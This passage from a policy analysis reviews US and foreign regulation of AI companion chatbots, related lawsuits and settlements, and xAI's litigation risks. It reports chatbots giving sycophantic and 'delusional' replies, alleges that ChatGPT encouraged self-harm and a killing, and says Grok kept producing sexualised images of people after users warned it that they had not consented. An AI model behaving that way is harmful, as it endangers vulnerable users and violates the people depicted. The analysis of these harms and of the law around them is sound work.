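The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the company to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by message, conversation or user. If a court counted one violation per affected teenager, the maximum penalties for 14,400 teenagers would equal the $360 million a year that a million companion subscribers might pay.

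Users can't sue under this law themselves. The original bill would have let injured users seek punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The law's text gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, although Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave June.

The age rule will probably affect xAI more than OpenAI. Conger could reach Ani by entering an adult's birth year, but New York won't accept a user's own claim to be an adult. OpenAI already combines age prediction with an optional selfie check, which might satisfy the law. If it does, OpenAI may not be liable for a 15-year-old whom its software misclassifies as an adult, because the law protects minors only if the company has "actual knowledge" of their age or hasn't properly checked it.

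### Washington and the attorneys general

The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced by Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors. It would also require every chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit exchanges with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

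Other federal proposals have stalled because the two chambers disagree. In June the House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the House had removed a "duty of care" that senators consider essential. Such a duty would generally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, which cover addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

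The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can order companies to provide information without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they made money from engagement, tested companion chatbots for harm and enforced age limits. The answers could show whether product teams rewarded the time users spent, which outsiders usually can't see. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings, but SpaceX still listed the inquiry as a risk in 2026.

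On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of American states and territories wrote to AI companies about chatbots' sycophantic and "delusional" replies (Attorneys General, 2025). They warned that existing laws on defective products and unfair business practices might apply. Their 16 demands included safety tests before release, independent audits and a way to recall dangerous chatbots.

Two of the demands address the commercial pressures on labs. The attorneys general wanted companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to judge leaders by safety results as well as growth. They also warned against giving users' thumbs-up ratings too much influence over training, citing OpenAI's explanation of its April 2025 mistake. The letter gave companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to these changes, but it has no legal force of its own.

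### Which rules reach a general assistant?

Microsoft's Copilot is a useful test case because Microsoft promotes it as a companion and sells it for practical tasks, but doesn't allow romantic interactions. The legal interpretations in this section are likely readings, not court rulings.

| Rule or inquiry | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach Copilot? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | Probably |
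| California's 2026 law | Signed | Unclear |
| New York's first law | In force | Arguable |
| New York's second law | Starts 1 January 2027 | Almost certainly |
| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee | Some duties would; the companion ban is arguable |
| FTC's orders | No findings published | No, Microsoft didn't receive one |
| Attorneys general's letter | Not binding | Yes, Microsoft received it |

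SB 243 applies to chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship. Copilot probably qualifies because it remembers users and Microsoft expects them to form lasting relationships with it. New York's first law covers systems designed to simulate such a relationship, so Microsoft could argue that it designed Copilot for a different purpose.

That argument is much harder to make under New York's second law, which covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. It exempts research and technical tools only if they can't discuss other subjects, and Copilot can discuss almost anything. The law would also cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the same reason.

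The GUARD Act would bar minors only from AI companions, but Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that it would require age verification for all chatbots. Microsoft would therefore have to check users' ages even if Copilot didn't count as a companion.

The FTC sent orders to several makers of general assistants, but not to Microsoft or Anthropic. The attorneys general wrote to both, as well as to dedicated companion companies such as Luka and Nomi. Regulators' scrutiny therefore extends well beyond dedicated apps, although a company can still dispute how the older laws apply to a particular assistant.

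### What the courts have decided

The best-known lawsuit over a companion chatbot ended without a trial. A Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Google and Character.AI settled the case in January 2026 (Browning, 2026, *Stealing Hearts, and Data*). They also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

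Google agreed to settle over an app it neither owned nor ran, after hiring the app's founders and licensing its technology. Other labs may therefore worry about liability even if they leave the companion to a partner. The settlement doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the boy's death, however, and it sets no legal precedent on that question.

In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. The state had accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of its social networks. When the trial opened in February, Meta's lawyer argued that the company had repeatedly warned people that harmful content got through (Poritz, 2026, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*). Chatbots played very little part in the trial.

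The verdict should still matter to companies that sell companions, because many states have similar laws against misleading consumers. A company can reduce its risk of liability by making its product safer, but it can also do so by making fewer promises. Deception law could therefore discourage the safety commitments that outsiders most need. A duty to test products and publish the results would make it harder for companies to avoid liability by promising less.

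The wrongful-death suits against OpenAI have not produced a known verdict. By March 2026 the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, including one from the Raine family. Another plaintiff, who is also suing Microsoft, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mentally ill Connecticut man to kill his mother and himself. In the Raine case OpenAI argued that the user had broken its terms of use. That defence would be weaker for the Connecticut mother's death, because the conversations were her son's.

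Levy reported that eight state governments also sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults in violation of consumer protection laws. If the states win, a court could order changes to ChatGPT for everyone in those states, whereas a family that wins its own suit usually gets only money.

### How much of SpaceX's reserve concerns Grok

SpaceX's share-sale filing includes a figure for legal risk that covers much more than Grok. In the filing, SpaceX warned investors about less restrained modes, including Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode. It also disclosed proposed class actions over sexualised images of minors, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

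By December 2025 SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, and only "some" of this could stem from complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX's IPO filing doesn't give Grok's share, according to AI Productivity's *SpaceX IPO Filing Names Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Litigation Risk*. Swift (2026) reported in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* that SpaceX's other legal disputes involve privacy, patents and content moderation. None of the reserve is known to concern Ani.

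How large the cost seems depends heavily on how much of the reserve concerned Grok. A tenth of the reserve would equal less than two months of payments from a million companion subscribers at $30 a month, and half would equal almost nine months. The whole reserve was 2.8% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, but about a sixth of its AI segment's revenue.

By August 2026 the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX may have paid some claims or lowered its estimates. The reserve covers only losses that are "probable and reasonably estimable", so it can leave out a potentially very expensive lawsuit whose outcome is still uncertain.

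Investigations could cost SpaceX more than lawsuits if they close off whole markets. In April 2026, authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil, Ireland and California were investigating Grok's images, and Musk had just ignored a summons from French prosecutors (Satter, Wang and Dastin, 2026). Musk had not abandoned sexual material despite these risks. In March he declared that anything allowed in an R-rated film was allowed in Grok's image generator.

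### Have outside rules changed products?

The clearest evidence that law changed a product comes from xAI's image editor. In January 2026 xAI said it would block sexualised edits of real people in places where they were illegal. Limiting the block to those places suggests that the company was responding to the law and not only to public embarrassment. But the restrictions didn't work well. Satter and colleagues report that in February Grok was still making sexualised images of people after users warned it that those people hadn't consented.

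Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, although no law yet required this. It cited questions from regulators. The FTC had ordered the company to provide information the month before, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act the week of the announcement, and families were already suing the company. These pressures probably all contributed, and their effects would be hard to separate.

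Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters shortly before the New Mexico trial, although it had already been planning new parental controls. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers before a Senate hearing on chatbots, according to a headline in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. The timing of both changes suggests that outside pressure had some effect, but companies often work on such changes for months.

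Outside the United States, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, the same month that Luka removed erotic chat from Replika. The order may have hastened the removal, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. In May 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million, partly for unclear privacy notices and the lack of an age check, according to Browning.

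Nearly all these changes protect teenagers or people in photographs. There is little evidence that regulation has led a frontier lab to withdraw a companion product from adults. OpenAI abandoned its planned adult mode partly because of legal risk, but much of that risk concerned minors who might get past the age check.

### Objections to the new laws

Many adults enjoy companions without apparent harm, and a government should have strong evidence before it interferes with a private conversation. Most of the new rules respect this by restricting what minors can use. But they affect adults too, because a company can't identify minors without checking everyone. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York employers' group, makes this objection to the state's second law.

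An adult in New York who refuses an age check will get a more limited chatbot, because the law forbids chatbots to use health details or personal matters from an unverified user's earlier sessions. This would stop a companion chatbot from exploiting a lonely teenager's disclosures, but it would also stop an ordinary assistant from using earlier details to give safer answers. Someone who mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe on Thursday would have to mention the allergy again or risk a dangerous suggestion.

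Age checks also carry a privacy risk, because they could link someone's identity to intimate conversations. According to Browning, a hacker stole a large database of conversations, many of them sexually explicit, from the companion service Muah.ai in 2024. New York tries to limit this risk by requiring companies to delete age data immediately and to offer an age check that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. These safeguards make the law much easier to defend, though they depend on companies actually deleting the data.

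The wording of New York's law is another problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A tutor that says "well done" might be encouraging a student or flattering them. The attorney general can issue more precise rules, and her office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Until she does, cautious companies may remove harmless features.

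Complying with different state laws could also be expensive. Twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, prefers parental controls, industry standards and narrower safeguards (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). A single federal law would resolve conflicts between state rules, but Congress hasn't passed one. Parental controls do little for teenagers whose parents don't use them, and OpenAI's alerts to parents often failed in tests.

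Strict rules may also push users towards companies that ignore the rules. Suppose a regulated companion seriously harms 1% of its teenage users and an obscure app harms 3%. Banning teenagers from the regulated companion reduces total harm only if fewer than a third of them move to the obscure app. Nobody seems to have measured what share of Character.AI's teenage users moved to less regulated apps.

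New York's attorney general can sue companies outside the state, but she may struggle to find a small foreign developer or collect a fine from it. Frontier labs are much easier to regulate, and their assistants reach far more people than any obscure app. Even if some determined teenagers go elsewhere, others who would never have looked for a companion won't come across one in the app they use for homework.
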